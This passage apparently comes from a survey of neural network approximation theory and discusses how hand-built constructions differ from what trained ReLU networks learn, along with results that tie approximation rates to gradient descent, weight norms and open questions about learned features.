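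*Neural Network Approximation: A View from Polytope Decomposition* (2026) argues that networks usually can't learn the constructions in approximation proofs. Most of these constructions cut the input space into equal cubes, while a trained ReLU network divides it into irregular pieces that can adapt to the target. The paper offers a construction based on such pieces, although its weights are still chosen by hand. Gentile and Welper reach a similar conclusion by studying training. Their version of gradient descent reaches only networks close to a random starting point, and this smaller set has a much worse approximation rate than the full class. The set also depends on the initialization and scaling of the weights, so we can't define it without describing the training.

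The joint theorems suggest a compromise in which approximation theorems include more than the number of parameters. Jiao and colleagues need bounds on the norms of the weights, and Madhow and Wang need to know how much the small network's output changes when its weights change slightly. One can study both properties without training a network. Whether a network can learn useful features is harder to study this way, because the features depend on the data and the optimizer's path. Zhao lists the connection between learned features and generalization as a key open problem.
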